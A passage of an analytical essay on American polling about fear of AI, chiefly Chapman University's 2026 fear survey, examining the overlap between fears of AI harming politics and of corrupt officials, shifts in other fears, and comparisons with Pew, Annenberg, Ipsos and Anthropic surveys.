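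Other polling supports the explanation about money but suggests that ordinary self-enrichment matters more. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, gave 2,000 people a list of concerns about corruption. The most common choices, at 79% each, were officials using their office for personal financial gain and a lack of consequences for officials accused of corruption. Fewer people chose officials' dependence on special interests (65%) or campaign contributions from billionaires (64%). In the same survey, 88% agreed that corruption is responsible for big problems the government has failed to solve, such as crime or the cost of living. For them, fear of corruption can include many of their other worries.

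Pfaff said in 2025 that majorities across party lines share the fear. The key findings for 2024 and 2025 don't give percentages for each party, but they show that the most left-leaning and most right-leaning Americans were the most afraid in 2024, a pattern that party averages could hide. Chapman did publish party percentages for a related item, the outcome of the 2024 presidential election, which 56% of Democrats, 54% of independents and 50.4% of Republicans feared.

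People in both parties fear corrupt officials, but Chapman's researchers wrote in 2024 that partisans see corruption mainly as the other party's problem. UMass Poll's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans largely agree on what counts as corruption, but apply a double standard when a president of their own party uses federal agencies to investigate opponents. They may do the same when judging the use of AI in politics.

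### How many people hold both fears?

Based on the two published shares, between 13.0% and 51.9% of adults hold both fears. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller share, 51.9%. The shares, 61.1% and 51.9%, add up to 113.0%, so at least 13.0% of adults must have given both answers. If the answers were independent, the overlap would be 0.611 × 0.519, or 31.7%.

| Relation between the two fears | Afraid of both | Share afraid of AI harming politics, among people who fear corruption | The same share, among people who don't |
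|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 13.0% | 21.3% | 100% |
| Independent | 31.7% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 41.5% | 67.8% | 26.9% |
| Largest possible overlap | 51.9% | 84.9% | 0% |

The limits are too wide to show how much the two fears overlap. At one extreme, everyone who feared AI's effects on politics would also have feared corrupt officials. At the other, everyone who didn't fear corrupt officials would have feared AI's effects on politics.

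An overlap above 31.7% would not be enough to show a special link between the two fears. Some people are more anxious than others and answer "Afraid" to almost everything, so any two fears on the list will be somewhat correlated. If each of these two fears had a correlation of 0.5 with general fearfulness and they were otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and 37.8% of adults would hold both.

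### General distrust, or fear of deception?

Fear of AI in politics may be an extension of a general distrust of people in power. Respondents may see AI as a new tool for officials, donors and companies they already distrusted. Pfaff's explanation of the fear of corrupt officials would mostly fit the fear of AI in politics too, especially for anyone thinking of the AI industry's election spending. In Chapman University's *Biggest Fear Factor* (2015), Christopher Bader similarly described that year's top three fears as linked: corrupt officials, cyber-terrorism and companies tracking personal information.

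Alternatively, fear of AI's effects on politics may be a separate fear of deception and manipulation by anyone, including a foreign government, a losing candidate or a teenager with a video generator. Someone who trusted every government official could still have this fear.

A September survey by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, offers some support for both. Nearly half of adults (46%) were extremely or very concerned about the federal government tampering directly with election outcomes, a fear of people in power that doesn't depend on AI. But only 37% said it is easy to know whether information they come across is true, and about half thought campaign messages from each party are rarely or never based on facts. People who already struggle to tell what is true have reason to fear a technology that makes convincing fakes, no matter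 who uses it.

That survey also asked about AI and found continued skepticism. No published study appears to have tested whether the same people fear both corrupt officials and AI's effect on politics. *Corruption perceptions* (Beaulieu Bacchus and Boulding, 2026), the closest research, used surveys from Latin America and an experiment in the United States to show that people's confidence that elections are fair affects which political practices they judge to be corrupt. If AI fakes made people doubt elections, those people might also start to judge corruption differently. The two fears could then be linked even if they began separately.

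Trends among Republicans are evidence against the simplest version of the distrust explanation, in which fear of AI rises and falls with distrust of the government. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of people with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats but rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans. Yet the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, according to Gallup (2026).

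This evidence is indirect. The surveys covered different periods, and people can trust the government more while trusting companies less. The evidence also doesn't rule out a broader distrust of everyone with power, in business as well as government. Fear of corruption seems closer to that broader distrust, because majorities in both parties reported it in 2024 under Joe Biden and in 2025 under Trump.

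Chapman's earlier surveys give another reason to doubt that fears about technology simply follow fear of corruption. Fear of corruption and fear of computers replacing people in the workforce both declined between 2019 and 2022. From 2022 to 2025, fear of corruption rose by 7.0 points, while fear of technology taking jobs rose by 21.6 points, from 27.6% for computers to 49.2% for AI. Replacing "computers" with "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in the question may account for some of the difference, and fear about jobs is only a rough guide to fear about politics.

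Belief in corruption is now so common that it can't explain much about who fears AI. In the UMass poll, 97% said there is at least some corruption in the federal government, and three-quarters said there is a great deal. YouGov's *Three-quarters of Americans think most or many elected officials are corrupt* (2026) found a similar consensus about elected officials. Almost everyone must therefore believe that some officials are corrupt, whether or not they fear AI in politics. If distrust does drive the fear of AI, that fear must depend on how strong people's distrust is.

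Each explanation is probably right about some respondents. A correlation between 0.25 and 0.5 would be typical of two political worries in one questionnaire, though this range is a guess. In that range, 38% to 44% of adults would hold both fears, and another 8% to 14% would fear AI harming politics without fearing corrupt officials.

### What individual answers could show

Once Chapman releases its 2026 data file, researchers will be able to measure the overlap. Separating the two explanations will take more work. Researchers could start by measuring each person's general fearfulness as their average answer about fears unrelated to politics or technology, such as sharks, heights and needles, and then compare people with similar averages.

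If distrust of the powerful drives the fear of AI in politics, people who fear corruption should still be more likely to fear AI's effect on politics after this adjustment. Few people should fear AI's effect on politics without also fearing corruption. The fear should also be strongest on the far left and far right, as fear of corruption was in 2024, and more common among people who fear the government tracking personal data.

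If the fear is mainly about deception by anyone, the adjustment should remove most of its link with fear of corruption, and a substantial group should report fearing AI in politics but not corrupt officials. Outside the AI questions, the fears most strongly correlated with the politics item should be of dangers from strangers, such as cyber-terrorism. Political ideology should matter less.

Similar wording could produce a strong correlation between the politics item and the other AI items, so such a correlation would be weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing the politics item with the economy item helps avoid this problem, because both name AI and a harm, but the harm in the economy item isn't political. If fear of corrupt officials correlated much more strongly with the politics item than with the economy item, the mention of AI could not explain the difference. The difference would suggest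 that answers to the politics item reflect feelings about politics as well as the technology.

The sample is large enough to detect a moderate difference between two correlations, but a small difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,221 respondents and the 2025 design effect, the margin of error on a single correlation is roughly ±0.06.

Even a clear result would not show whom respondents had in mind, because the politics item names no one. Chapman could find out by adding a follow-up question about who would do the harm, with options such as officials, companies, foreign governments and ordinary people.

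## Why did AI reach the top ten in 2026?

Two fears about AI reached the top ten in 2026 mainly because Chapman included them in its survey's list of fears for the first time. Most of the older fears near the top also fell that year, which made it easier for new ones to rank high. Neither fact shows that Americans had become more afraid of AI.

### What was new

AI fears entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, but the politics and economy items could not have ranked earlier because they were new that year. The workforce item, the only AI item on the 2024 and 2025 lists, has never reached the top ten. If Chapman had added no AI items in 2026, the top ten would again have included no AI fears.

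The two AI items in the top ten had no earlier rank for comparison, and the workforce item moved down the list. Some coverage still described the result as growing fear. On Marketplace, David Brancaccio agreed when his colleague Kimberly Adams asked whether AI was "climbing the ranks", and Ayhan's translation of the release also mentions a rise in fears of AI.

Fears about technology in general have ranked high for years. Brookings' *Terrifying technology tops list of American fears*, a commentary on an early wave of the survey, reported that three of the top five fears were about technology. Cyber-terrorism still ranked fourth in 2025.

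### Most older fears fell

Eight of the top ten fears in 2026 were also on the 2025 list. Their 2025 shares come from *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025).

| Fear | 2025 share | 2026 share | Change | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% | −8.0 | 1 | 1 |
| The US becoming involved in another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% | +2.7 | 5 (tie) | 2 |
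| People I love becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% | −7.1 | 2 | 4 |
| People I love dying | 55.3% | 50.6% | −4.7 | 5 (tie) | 5 (tie) |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% | −7.6 | 3 | 5 (tie) |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% | −3.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% | −4.1 | 12 | 9 |
| A terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% | −2.6 | 15 | 10 |

The two waves surveyed separate samples, so the margin of error on a change combines the margins of both: √(3.6² + 3.3²), or about ±4.9 percentage points. Only the falls in fear of corrupt officials, economic collapse and a loved one's serious illness exceed it. Fear of loved ones dying fell 4.7 points, just within the margin. Each of the other four changes, including the rise in fear of a world war, could be due to chance.

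The eight fears together give stronger evidence of a general decline. They fell by an average of 4.4 points. If each pair of fears had a correlation of 0.4, the margin of error on that average would be about ±3.4 points. The margin would be as large as the fall only if the correlations were close to 0.8, which is unlikely for fears as different as biological warfare and a parent's death.

The decline was probably larger than these eight fears show, because a fear that fell a long way would no longer be in the top ten. Four fears dropped out: cyber-terrorism, pollution of drinking water, Russia using nuclear weapons, and pollution of oceans, rivers and lakes. Cyber-terrorism was still among the fears in the 2026 survey, according to Marketplace, so its share must have fallen from 55.9% to 47.3% or less, a drop of at least 8.6 points. Fear of not having enough money for the future, eleventh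 in 2025, fell by at least 5.1 points.

In 2025, more than 50% of respondents shared each of 14 fears. In 2026, only six fears were that common, including the new politics item. Some fears still rose, as Kranjac noted in the remark Tangermann quoted. Since only one of the repeated fears in the top ten rose, most of the increases must have been further down the list.

Many fears have risen or fallen together before. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears, Waves 9 and 10 Compared* (2024) shows that fears of air pollution, break-ins and becoming seriously ill each rose by six or seven points between 2023 and 2024. Bader told The Spokesman-Review in 2024 that fear overall was "increasing dramatically". In 2023, Chapman University had noted that the percentages of people reporting fears had generally decreased since the January 2021 survey.

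The cause of the 2026 decline is unknown. Americans may have become less fearful, but a change in how Chapman ran the survey could also have lowered the percentages of people reporting many fears at once. The new AI items may also have contributed. For example, if they were on the same screen as cyber-terrorism, some respondents may have found cyber-terrorism less frightening by comparison.

### Where would the AI fears have ranked in 2025?

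The politics item's 2026 share of 51.9% would have ranked 13th in 2025, and the economy item's 49.7% would have ranked 17th. Tenth place in 2025 required 52.7%.

The politics item's 2026 result would have narrowly missed the top ten in 2024, when the tenth fear in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) was at 52.5%. In 2022 it would have ranked tenth, just ahead of biological warfare at 51.5%. The economy item would have missed the top ten in both years.

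This comparison assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people would have rated the AI items the same in 2025 as in 2026. If most fears fell between the two surveys, fear of AI harming politics may have fallen too, and its 2025 share would then have been above 51.9%. A share just 0.8 points higher would have tied for tenth place that year.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption. It adds each AI fear to the 2025 list separately. It tests a fall of 1.9 points, the smallest possible for the workforce item, and a fall of 4.4 points, the average for the eight repeated fears. The last row assumes that fear of AI rose by 4.4 points instead.

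| Assumed change from 2025 to 2026 | Politics item in 2025 | Economy item in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9%, 13th | 49.7%, 17th |
| Fell by 1.9 points | 53.8%, 8th | 51.6%, 13th |
| Fell by 4.4 points | 56.3%, 4th | 54.1%, 8th |
| Rose by 4.4 points | 47.5%, 22nd | 45.3%, 24th (tie) |

The decline in other fears therefore helps to explain AI's place in the top ten only if fear of AI did not decline as much. If all these fears fell by about the same amount, AI harming politics would also have been in the 2025 top ten if Chapman had asked about it. AI could not have reached the top ten in 2026 without the new items, but it might have done so without the decline in other fears.

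### The one AI fear with an earlier score

The workforce item is the survey's only direct evidence of how a fear about AI changed between 2025 and 2026. The share of respondents who reported this fear fell from 49.2% in 2025, when it ranked 17th, to at most 47.3% in 2026.

A fall that small could be chance, since the share would have had to drop to about 44% to exceed the margin of error. A reader who commented on Karapaia's article ranked cyber-terrorism 14th, at 45.7%, but gave no source. If that figure is right, the workforce item, which ranked below cyber-terrorism, fell by at least 3.5 points.

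The item fell from 17th to somewhere between 20th and 25th, but at least three of the new AI items ranked above it: politics, the economy and probably the environment. Without the new items, it would have ranked between 17th and 22nd, so it may not have fallen relative to the older fears.

Fear of AI replacing workers thus seems to have followed the general decline, or at least not to have departed much from it. This makes it more plausible that fear of AI harming politics also fell, but the two fears could have moved differently. The 2026 survey took place in a midterm election year, when people may have paid more attention to AI in campaigns than to AI at work.

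Other polls give little sign that concern about AI was falling. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. But that question is about AI's overall role, and someone can remain concerned about AI while feeling less afraid of a particular harm.

### Did conflict with Iran raise other fears?

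Bader suggested reasons for some of the other changes in the top ten. In Ayhan's translation, Bader said that fear of another world war had risen markedly and that the recent conflict with Iran seemed to have influenced it. Bader added that increased fear of biological warfare and terrorism might reflect the same general uncertainty.

The shares for biological warfare and a terrorist attack both fell, but the two fears moved into the top ten because others dropped below them. Both had also been in the top ten in 2024, when a terrorist attack ranked ninth and biological warfare tenth, each with more than 52%.

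The conflict could still have kept these two fears from falling further. The five repeated fears unrelated to war or terrorism fell by an average of 6.2 points. Fear of biological warfare fell by 2.1 points less than that, and fear of a terrorist attack by 3.6 points less, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

Bader's explanation fits the fear of a world war better. That fear's 2.7-point rise is not clear evidence by itself, and it would have ranked second in 2026 even if it had stayed at 55.3%. But the other seven repeated fears fell by an average of 5.4 points, so fear of a world war gained 8.1 points relative to them. The margin of error on that difference would be about ±5.2 points if answers to the items were uncorrelated, and smaller if they were positively correlated. Something probably made war an exception to the general decline, and a conflict involving the United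 States is an obvious possible cause.

Fear of Iran using nuclear weapons fell from 48.0% in 2025 to at most 47.3% in 2026, when it was outside the top ten. If Iran was the reason, one might expect that fear to have risen too. By contrast, fear of Russia using nuclear weapons ranked third in Chapman University's 2022 list, at 59.6%, in a survey taken soon after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The comparison isn't exact, because Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and Iran is not known to have any nuclear weapons. People could fear that a conflict with Iran would spread without expecting Iran to use a nuclear weapon.

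Rasmussen Reports' *More See Foreign Terrorism as Threat Now*, published in October 2026, gives Bader some support. It reported that voters had become more concerned about foreign terrorist attacks after the war with Iran. However, Chapman asked about any terrorist attack, and it collected its answers about six months earlier, so concern may have grown in between.

### Has fear of AI harming politics grown?

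The Chapman survey can't answer this question yet, because the politics item has only one score.

A second score would help if Chapman kept the item's wording, answer options and position the same. With another sample of about 1,220 people and the same design effect, the margin of error on the change would be about ±4.6 points. The share would have to rise above 56.5% or fall below 47.3% to show a clear change in one year. A slower trend would take several surveys to detect.

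Researchers should also compare any change in the politics item with the changes in older fears. If it rose by five points and most other fears rose by the same amount, Americans would be more afraid of AI harming politics, but the cause might have little to do with AI. If the other fears stayed level, a cause specific to AI or politics would be more likely. Comparing the politics item with the economy item and the fear of corrupt officials could then help show which.

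## Who fears AI's effect on politics most?

Karapaia reported that in Chapman's 2026 survey, 55% of people who never use AI were afraid or very afraid of it harming the political process, compared with 46% of those who use it at least weekly. Press reports did not break down this fear by party, age or education. Other polls suggest that Democrats and younger adults are more worried than Republicans and older adults.

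### How certain is the 9-point gap?

The gap is probably real, but its margin of error depends on how many respondents were in each group, and the press reports don't say. For two separate groups of people, the margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × [p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂])

Here p₁ is the share of weekly AI users who are afraid, n₁ is the number of weekly users who responded, p₂ and n₂ are the same figures for people who never use AI, and d is the design effect. The formula has no correlation term because nobody is in both groups.

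Other surveys suggest how large the groups are, though they define AI use differently. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of adults used chatbots. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 16% of adults had not used AI in the past month, while 38% had used it many times or almost every day. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported that 65% had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week.

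The table applies these figures to Chapman's 1,221 respondents, with the 2025 design effect of 1.35. The 30% for weekly users in the Pew row and the 15% for people who never use AI in the Rainie and Anderson row are guesses. Occasional users are the respondents in neither group.

| Source of the assumed sizes | Weekly users | Never use AI | Occasional users | Share of occasional users afraid | Margin on the 9-point gap |
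|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 30% | 50% | 20% | 53% | ±7.5 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 38% | 16% | 46% | 56% | ±9.7 points |
| Rainie and Anderson | 65% | 15% | 20% | 69% | ±9.3 points |

With the Pew sizes, the gap is larger than its margin of error. With the Annenberg sizes, the gap is slightly smaller than its margin. Even then, if nothing else were known, there would be about a 97% probability that the fear is more common among people who never use AI. A design effect as large as Annenberg's would add about one percentage point to each margin.

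The fifth column shows the percentage of occasional users who must have been afraid for the total to be 51.9%. With Rainie and Anderson's figure, it would be 69%, which is hard to believe because it is far higher than in either of the other groups. If occasional users were no more afraid than people who never use AI, weekly users made up at most about 40% of Chapman's sample. Chapman may have worded its question about AI use differently, or its respondents may have used AI less.

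If the Annenberg sizes are closest, occasional users were about as afraid as people who never use AI, and only regular users were different. Annenberg's own respondents showed the same pattern that spring, when 46% of non-users and 47% of light users expected AI's overall impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 34% of heavy users. In June and July, though, the share fell with each level of use, from 54% of non-users to 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users.

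### Does using AI reduce the fear?

Chapman's researchers said they can't tell whether using AI made people less afraid. David Brancaccio of Marketplace couldn't tell from the data either, but he suggested that people might come to trust AI as they become familiar with it, or that people who like technology might already be optimists.

Familiarity with AI could reduce fear by showing people what it can't do. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, an analysis by the US research organization Economic Innovation Group, compared this to exposure therapy, in which patients lose a fear by facing it. Workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely to call it a threat to jobs than workers who used it.

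It is less obvious why using AI would calm fears about politics. Someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every day and learn nothing about faked campaign videos. Using AI can also be unsettling. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 22% of language model users said they had felt manipulated.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely impact on many subjects, so its results show where users and non-users disagree. The table gives the percentage of each group that expected a negative impact over the next ten years. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

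| Subject | Survey | Non-users | Heavy users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | June–July | 49% | 31% | 18 points |
| Effectiveness of government services | February–March | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Children's safety online | June–July | 66% | 55% | 11 points |
| The economy | February–March | 44% | 34% | 10 points |
| Accuracy of news and information online | June–July | 57% | 49% | 8 points |
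| The environment | June–July | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| Jobs | June–July | 58% | 57% | 1 point |
| Privacy and data security | June–July | 68% | 69% | −1 point |

Each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the smaller ones could be due to chance. Still, if using AI made people calmer about it in general, the gap should appear on every subject, but there was almost none on jobs or privacy. The jobs result also differs greatly from EIG's, perhaps because EIG studied only workers and asked about a threat.

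The gap was widest for education, where many users have seen AI help them. Using AI may reassure people only about things they have seen it do well. Few people have seen AI improve an election, so the gap for politics would then be smaller, and Chapman's 9 points is close to the gap for online news. But the same pattern could appear if people who already expected AI to help them learn were more likely to start using it.

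Fear may also keep people from using AI. Someone who believes AI is damaging democracy might refuse to use it on principle or because they distrust its answers. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Negative views of AI's impact on the country also became more common among non-users and less common among users, as would happen if some of AI's critics had stopped using it.

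This evidence is weak because the increase among non-users, from 46% to 54%, is within the margin of error. The share of them who weren't sure also fell from 23% to 15%, so some may have just made up their minds. But 1,241 people answered both surveys, and their individual answers could provide a better test. If fear keeps people away from AI, users with negative views in the spring should have been more likely to stop using it by the summer. If using AI reduces fear, people who started using it should have become less negative.

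### Age and party

Users could also be less afraid because some third factor makes people both more likely to use AI and less likely to fear it. Age seems to work in the opposite direction. In Annenberg's summer survey, 34% of people aged 65 and over had not used AI in the past month, compared with 15% of those under 30, but younger adults were more negative about it.

Neither Annenberg survey had an item on elections or democracy. The closest items were on government services, asked in February and March, and the accuracy of online news, asked in June and July. The table shows the percentage of each group who expected AI's impact to be negative.

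| Group | Government services | Accuracy of online news |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 31% | 51% |
| Democrats | 37% | 57% |
| Independents | 25% | 52% |
| Republicans | 26% | 45% |
| Aged 18–29 | 36% | 63% |
| Aged 30–49 | 39% | 52% |
| Aged 50–64 | 23% | 51% |
| Aged 65 and over | 22% | 43% |

Users are younger on average than non-users. If young people are more afraid of AI harming the political process, age alone would make users more worried than non-users, and comparing only people of the same age would probably widen Chapman's 9-point gap. But the age difference Annenberg found may not apply to Chapman's question, because Annenberg asked what people expect rather than what they fear.

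Party affiliation can't explain much of the gap either, because Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally. In the summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used it in the past month. Independents were less likely to use it, but they made up only about one in eight respondents.

Education is harder to rule out. Graduates may use AI more at work and feel more able to spot a fake, but Annenberg's reports have no breakdown by education. A person's general outlook on technology is probably a better explanation than any demographic trait. EIG found that workers' existing beliefs predicted their views of AI much better than their age or party did. Chapman's questions about hope and worry over new technologies could help test this. If users and non-users who gave similar answers were equally afraid of AI harming politics, outlook would be a likely explanation. This would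 not be proof, because using AI might itself have made people more hopeful.

Party does seem to matter for the fear itself. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to make online news less accurate, and 11 points more likely to expect it to make government services worse. The difference was wider in an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 2026, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

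That question was about AI's risks in general, so the 24-point difference may not carry over to politics. Republicans who are relaxed about most uses of AI may still worry about what it could do to an election. On the other hand, some Democrats in 2026 may have worried that the Republican administration would use AI against them. If the party gap on Chapman's item were like the one on online news, party would divide Americans slightly more than AI use does.

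### Will the fear fade as more people use AI?

According to Karapaia, Chapman economist Seth Benzell thinks fear of AI may decline over time because the number of AI users is growing fast.

AI use has grown over the past two years. Pew found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026. AP-NORC found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% over the same period. By contrast, Annenberg found that more people reported not using AI in the summer of 2026 than in the spring, but that comparison covers only a few months.

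The effect on fear would be small, however. At the rates Chapman reported, if 10% of adults went from never using AI to using it weekly, the total share afraid would fall by 0.9 points, which is 10% of the 9-point gap between the two groups. The growth Pew measured amounts to about 17% of adults. Even if all these new users had become weekly users, the share afraid would have fallen by only about 1.5 points in two years, too little for a survey of Chapman's size to detect.

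For the share of adults who fear AI's effect on politics to fall to 47.3%, the figure for the tenth-ranked fear in 2026, just over half of all adults would have to switch from not using AI to using it weekly. There may not be that many non-users. If every adult used AI weekly, 46% would still be afraid.

These figures also hold only if using AI causes the whole 9-point gap. If the gap exists because fearful people avoid AI, those who start using it would still be afraid. The overall share afraid would stay the same, and the share among weekly users would rise above 46% as they joined. Later surveys could help show which is happening if Chapman publishes the shares for users and non-users again, along with the size of each group.

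So far, worry about AI has not fallen as use has grown. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, the first year after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. This flat trend doesn't refute Benzell, because an effect of a point or two could easily go unnoticed in it.

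The trend among young adults is harder to reconcile with Benzell's prediction. They are more likely than older people to use AI, yet the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited about it rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). In Gallup's polling, the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year. Using AI may still have reassured some young adults, but other factors must have raised concern in the group by more.

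Comparisons between countries don't support the prediction either. Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This shows that widespread use and widespread worry can go together, but it is weak evidence of how using AI affects any one person, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

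Benzell could be right that using AI calms people but wrong that fear will fall, because news about AI or a serious incident during an election could easily outweigh an effect this small.

### Does it matter which party uses the AI?

People's views of AI in campaigns depend partly on who they think is using it. Seulki Lee-Geiller studied how voters' trust and perceptions of election fairness change with the party they believe is using AI (University at Albany, *Study: Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI*, 2026). According to the title of Lee-Geiller's 2024 paper on the subject, listed in Cottin's *Droit électoral* (2024), AI use in campaigns changes how fair voters think an election is, and partisan bias drives the change.

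If this also applies to Chapman's politics item, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans could be afraid, each thinking of the other side's use of AI, even though Democrats worry more about AI in general. Chapman could test this by randomly assigning each respondent a question about AI use by Democrats, by Republicans or by campaigns in general.

Voters with a partisan bias don't necessarily punish the other party for using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* reports three studies of Americans: a representative survey of 1,199 people, an experiment with 1,985 on how different uses of AI affect political attitudes, and an experiment with 4,451 on whether deceptive use reduces support for a party. People disliked AI in campaigns, especially when it was deceptive, but deceptive use did not significantly reduce a party's favorability among its supporters, its opponents or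 independents.

This is compatible with Lee-Geiller's result, because someone can think an election was less fair without changing their opinion of either party. Opponents may also have already disliked the party so much that its favorability could not fall much further.

Deceptive use of AI did increase support for stricter regulation, including a complete ban on AI development. People who see a campaign deceive voters with AI may turn against the technology more than against the party. If so, Chapman's wording, which names only AI, may be close to how many Americans think about the problem.

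## Do other polls also find politics ahead of jobs?

One poll, in August 2025, also found more worry about AI's effect on politics than about lost jobs. In most others, jobs ranked ahead of elections or misinformation, but those polls mostly measured what people expected rather than what they feared, or covered misinformation rather than politics as a whole.

### Job loss came first in Anthropic's survey

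The largest of these surveys is by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic (2026) used the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Respondents flagged each harm that concerned them personally from a list of 20 possible harms from AI, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest point on the scale.

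Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%. Cognitive dependency, in which people who rely on AI can no longer think for themselves, was second at 56%, and misinformation was third at 52%. Job loss led in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans. The national margin of error was ±0.6 percentage points, so its 12-point lead over misinformation is too large to be due to chance. But people choose to join YouGov's panel, and a huge sample doesn't correct for any difference between them and everyone else.

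Anthropic's published results don't mention harm to elections or politics. If the survey included such an item, fewer than half of respondents were worried about it, because only job loss, dependency and misinformation worried a majority. Misinformation overlaps with political harm, but it also includes false health advice and leaves out government surveillance of critics and AI companies' spending on elections. So the finding that more people worried about jobs than about misinformation doesn't directly contradict Chapman's ranking of politics above jobs.

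Anthropic also counted milder concern than Chapman does. If Chapman had included people who were "slightly afraid" in 2025, its share for AI replacing people in the workforce would have been 78.8%, not 49.2%. Anthropic's figure for job loss was lower than 78.8%, perhaps because it asked which harms concerned people personally. Someone with a secure job or a pension might not have reported concern about job loss, even if they were a little afraid for other workers.

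### Polls that asked about both politics and jobs

One poll, conducted by the polling firm Ipsos for the news agency Reuters, matches Chapman's result. It surveyed 4,446 adults online between August 13 and 18, 2025, according to Quartz. Respondents rated their concern about several possible effects of AI, including its military use, electricity consumption and effect on relationships. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reported that political chaos was the top concern and job loss was second.

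BusinessWorld reported figures of 77% for AI being used to stir up political chaos and 71% for AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". Assuming a design effect like Chapman's, the margin of error on that 6-point gap was about two points, even if answers to the two questions were unrelated.

This result matters because politics still came first when both questions described something bad, which Chapman's workforce item did not. But the wording could have favored politics in other ways. "Permanently" describes an extreme outcome that some people who worry about layoffs would consider unlikely, and "political chaos" is more vivid than "harming the political process".

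Pew Research Center found jobs ahead of politics in August 2024. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, while 50% expected it to have a negative effect on US elections over the next 20 years and 51% expected a negative effect on the news people get.

More people were unsure about elections (23%) than about the number of jobs (16%), which explains part of the difference. Excluding people who were unsure, about 65% expected harm to elections and 76% expected fewer jobs, a gap of 11 points instead of 14.

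The two questions also offered different answer choices. Respondents could say AI's effect on elections would be positive, negative or equally both, while for jobs they chose between more jobs, fewer jobs and not much difference. More people predicted fewer jobs than predicted a negative effect on elections, but someone can expect fewer jobs without thinking AI's overall effect on work will be bad. Pew did use the positive-or-negative scale to ask about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, and 23% expected a positive effect, compared with 9% for elections.

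Pew asked AI experts the same questions, and they put politics ahead of jobs, as Chapman's respondents did. Of the experts, 61% expected AI to harm elections and 39% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. They were somewhat more pessimistic than the public about elections and much less pessimistic about jobs. The public therefore put jobs first in Pew's survey mostly because it was pessimistic about employment, not because it was confident about elections.

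The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 had no question on elections, but it used the same scale for every subject. 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on employment and jobs, compared with 51% for the accuracy of online news. The margin of error on that gap would be about five points if the two answers were unrelated, so concern about jobs probably was more common. Even more people expected a negative impact on privacy and data security (69%) and on children's safety online (61%). Chapman's list of AI harms, as the press reported it, did not include privacy or children's safety.

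Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* reported on concerns that voters described in their own words, so the order couldn't be affected by a pollster's choice of items. Job loss was a top concern across party lines, and the second major theme was the erosion of truth, including faked videos and AI-generated disinformation. These answers are good evidence that jobs come to mind easily, but weaker evidence of how many people fear each harm, because someone who writes about layoffs may also be afraid for elections and not mention it.

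Several other polls don't show whether people fear AI's effects on politics more than its effects on jobs, because their published results don't compare the two. Pew's published questions from June 2026 cover general concern and the number of jobs. Gallup's 2026 results cover jobs, overall harm and trust in businesses. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked how the government should handle AI in political ads, which measures support for rules rather than fear. Quinnipiac's September poll was mainly about human survival, company leaders and the pace of development. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), the October report on AP-NORC's poll, gives a figure for opinion on the speed of AI development but none for a particular harm.

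Chapman and Ipsos both asked how afraid or concerned people were about harm to politics, and both found politics ahead of jobs. Jobs ranked higher in polls that asked for predictions, or that asked about misinformation or news. Two surveys are too few to establish a rule, but the polls may disagree less than their headlines suggest.

### Own jobs, national jobs and the economy

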